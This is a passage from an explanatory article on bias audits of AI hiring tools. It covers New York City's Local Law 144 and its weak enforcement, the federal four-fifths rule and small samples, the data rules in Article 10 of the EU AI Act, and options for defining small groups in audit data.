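Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed public comments on the draft rules and interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Hiring platforms and software vendors told the city that the rules were too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups wanted the city to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but the city kept it.

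Auditors had trouble obtaining data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the records, and some refused access or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor said there was so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily choose records that made a tool look good. Others said that auditors often inferred people's race or sex from their names despite the ban on doing so. One client with no data on sex had assumed an even split between men and women.

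The interviewees also described benefits. Some clients shared more data once early results suggested a problem, and one auditor said the audits had prompted companies to document their AI systems. Most of the auditors thought the law was well-intentioned but not very effective. Groves and colleagues conclude that it has failed to protect applicants, partly because an employer can keep using a tool whatever the audit finds. DCWP confirms that the law requires no particular action in response, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

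### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Timko and Schmidt describe the state's review in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which conducts many bias audits. They report that DCWP had checked 32 companies with published audits and found very little wrong. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential violations, some concerning the data and methods. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and most never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

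DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of the audits and a check that employers repeat them every year. It declined to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints, and it would not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

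DCWP has since become more active under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that the agency has more funding, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

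The data requirements are unlikely to change soon. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes no new rules on hiring audits. Stricter enforcement could increase the number of published audits, but an audit can comply with the current rules and still combine unrelated jobs or omit a group of 19,000.

### The federal guidelines

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, employers should check each job for adverse impact at least once a year, for every racial, ethnic or sex group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the employer's relevant workforce. Employers with fewer than 100 staff can keep simpler records.

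New York applies its 2% threshold to the data in the audit, which gives small groups less protection than the federal guidelines do. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the local labour force but only 1% of a company's applicants, perhaps because the company has a reputation for rejecting them. Under the federal guidelines, the company should check how its hiring affects the group. Under New York's rules, the auditor can omit the group's impact ratio because so few of its members applied.

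The guidelines also cover small samples. In 1979, the agencies gave the example of an employer that hires three of 20 male applicants and one of ten female applicants. The hiring rates are 15% and 10%, so the impact ratio is 0.67, below four-fifths. The agencies considered four hires too few to establish adverse impact. If one of the jobs had gone to a woman instead of a man, the rates would have been 10% for men and 20% for women.

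The agencies did not treat such a result as proof of fairness. They said an employer with too few hires to judge should keep collecting records until it had enough or the job changed substantially. If the lower rate for women persisted long enough to form a pattern, it would count as adverse impact. The agencies could also consider results from other places where employers had used the same procedure in the same way and in similar circumstances. New York's rules also allow such pooling but don't require the circumstances to be similar.

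The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed withdrawing the guidelines. The proposal follows an April 2025 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group disproportionately, even without proof of intent. He argued in the order that such rules push employers towards racial balancing to avoid being sued. Withdrawal would not end disparate-impact lawsuits, because Congress wrote that form of liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. But employers and courts would lose the agencies' shared guidance on when numbers are too small to rely on.

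### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruiting, credit scoring and some policing. Article 10 covers the data that a provider, usually the developer, uses to train, validate and test such a system. It sets three main requirements for the content of the data:

- **Quality.** The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose.
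- **Groups.** The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A combination of datasets can meet this requirement together.
- **Setting.** The data must reflect the places and circumstances of use, as far as the purpose requires. A hiring tool that learned only from US applications may not meet this requirement in Portugal.

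The provider must also record where the data came from and how it prepared them, and assess whether it has enough suitable data. It must examine the data for biases likely to harm people's safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. It must identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance with the Act and decide how to address them.

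These requirements set no numerical threshold, so it's hard to tell when a small group has enough records. In the hiring example, a provider could argue that 100 Black women over 50 among 10,000 applicants are sufficient because they match the group's share of the target population. A critic could reply that 100 people are too few to detect a 10-point gap reliably. The provider is interpreting representativeness as proportional shares and the critic as coverage, and the wording of Article 10 allows both interpretations.

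Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that vague rules give providers flexibility, but object that the practical meaning of detecting and reducing bias remains "completely undefined". A single minimum number of records would still not suit the Act well, because the Act covers systems as different as exam scoring and border control, and the number needed depends on the metric and on how common the outcome is.

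EU data protection law puts special limits on the use of data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Article 10 lets providers use the restricted data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate. The provider must limit reuse, secure the data, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

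Another condition forbids the provider from sending the data to other parties or giving them access to it. This protects people whose ethnicity or disability is recorded in the data, but it could make it hard for an outside auditor to check the provider's results.

The duties for hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's proposal would also let more organisations, including employers that use high-risk systems, process sensitive data to detect bias.

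The Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025. The two drafts that matter most for fairness audits are prEN 18284, on dataset quality and governance, and prEN 18283, on bias management. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a finished standard, authorities will presume that a provider that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Without one, each provider has to decide what "sufficiently representative" means and defend its choice to the authorities.

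In the EU, the provider describes its data in technical documentation that it keeps for the authorities, so applicants can't see it even if the data are well documented. New York's employers must post their results online, but an applicant can read an impact ratio there without knowing whether the data behind it are any good.

### Percentage, minimum count or precision

A law that lets auditors treat small groups differently needs to define "small". The table compares three rules, assuming the tool selects 30% of everyone. The minimum count is 30 people, and the precision rule requires enough people to estimate an impact ratio to within 0.2.

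| People in the data | People in the group | Margin of error on the group's selection rate | Below 2% of the data? | Below 30 people? | Too imprecise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 28 points | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 40 | 14 points | No | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9 points | Yes | No | Yes |
| 50,000 | 400 | 4.5 points | Yes | No | No |
| 1,000,000 | 19,000 | 0.7 points | Yes | No | No |

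The percentage rule is easy to apply and leaves little room for dispute, which helps small employers without a statistician. It also made some sense for a single workplace, where 2% of the staff might be a handful of people. But the precision of an auditor's estimate for a group depends on how many people are in it, not on their share of the data. As datasets grow, the rule lets auditors omit larger groups.

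A minimum count avoids that problem and is almost as simple. Its weakness is that no single count suits every employer. If the comparison group's selection rate r is known and the two groups' true rates are equal, the number of people needed to estimate the impact ratio to within 0.2 is about

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − r) / r ≈ 96 × (1 − r) / r.

This gives 96 people when the tool selects half of applicants, 224 when it selects 30%, and about 1,825 when it selects 5%. A minimum of 30 is too low in all three cases, and far too low for a selective employer.

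A precision rule adjusts to the selection rate, but someone has to choose the margin of error, and employers may push for one that excuses them from reporting results. A company with 300 applicants might have no racial group large enough to meet it, and if the rule allowed the company to omit imprecise results, it could publish nothing on race. Regulators could prevent this by requiring auditors to publish every group's count and rate with an interval, and to mark imprecise results as unresolved rather than omit them.

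New York could make this change without collecting more data, because auditors must already publish the count and rate for omitted groups. The city would need to require intervals and replace the 2% option with the "unresolved" label.

It would also need a privacy exception, because the current rules require the auditor to publish a selection rate even for a category with one applicant. A minimum count is the right tool for this, because the risk of exposing someone depends mainly on how few people are in the category.
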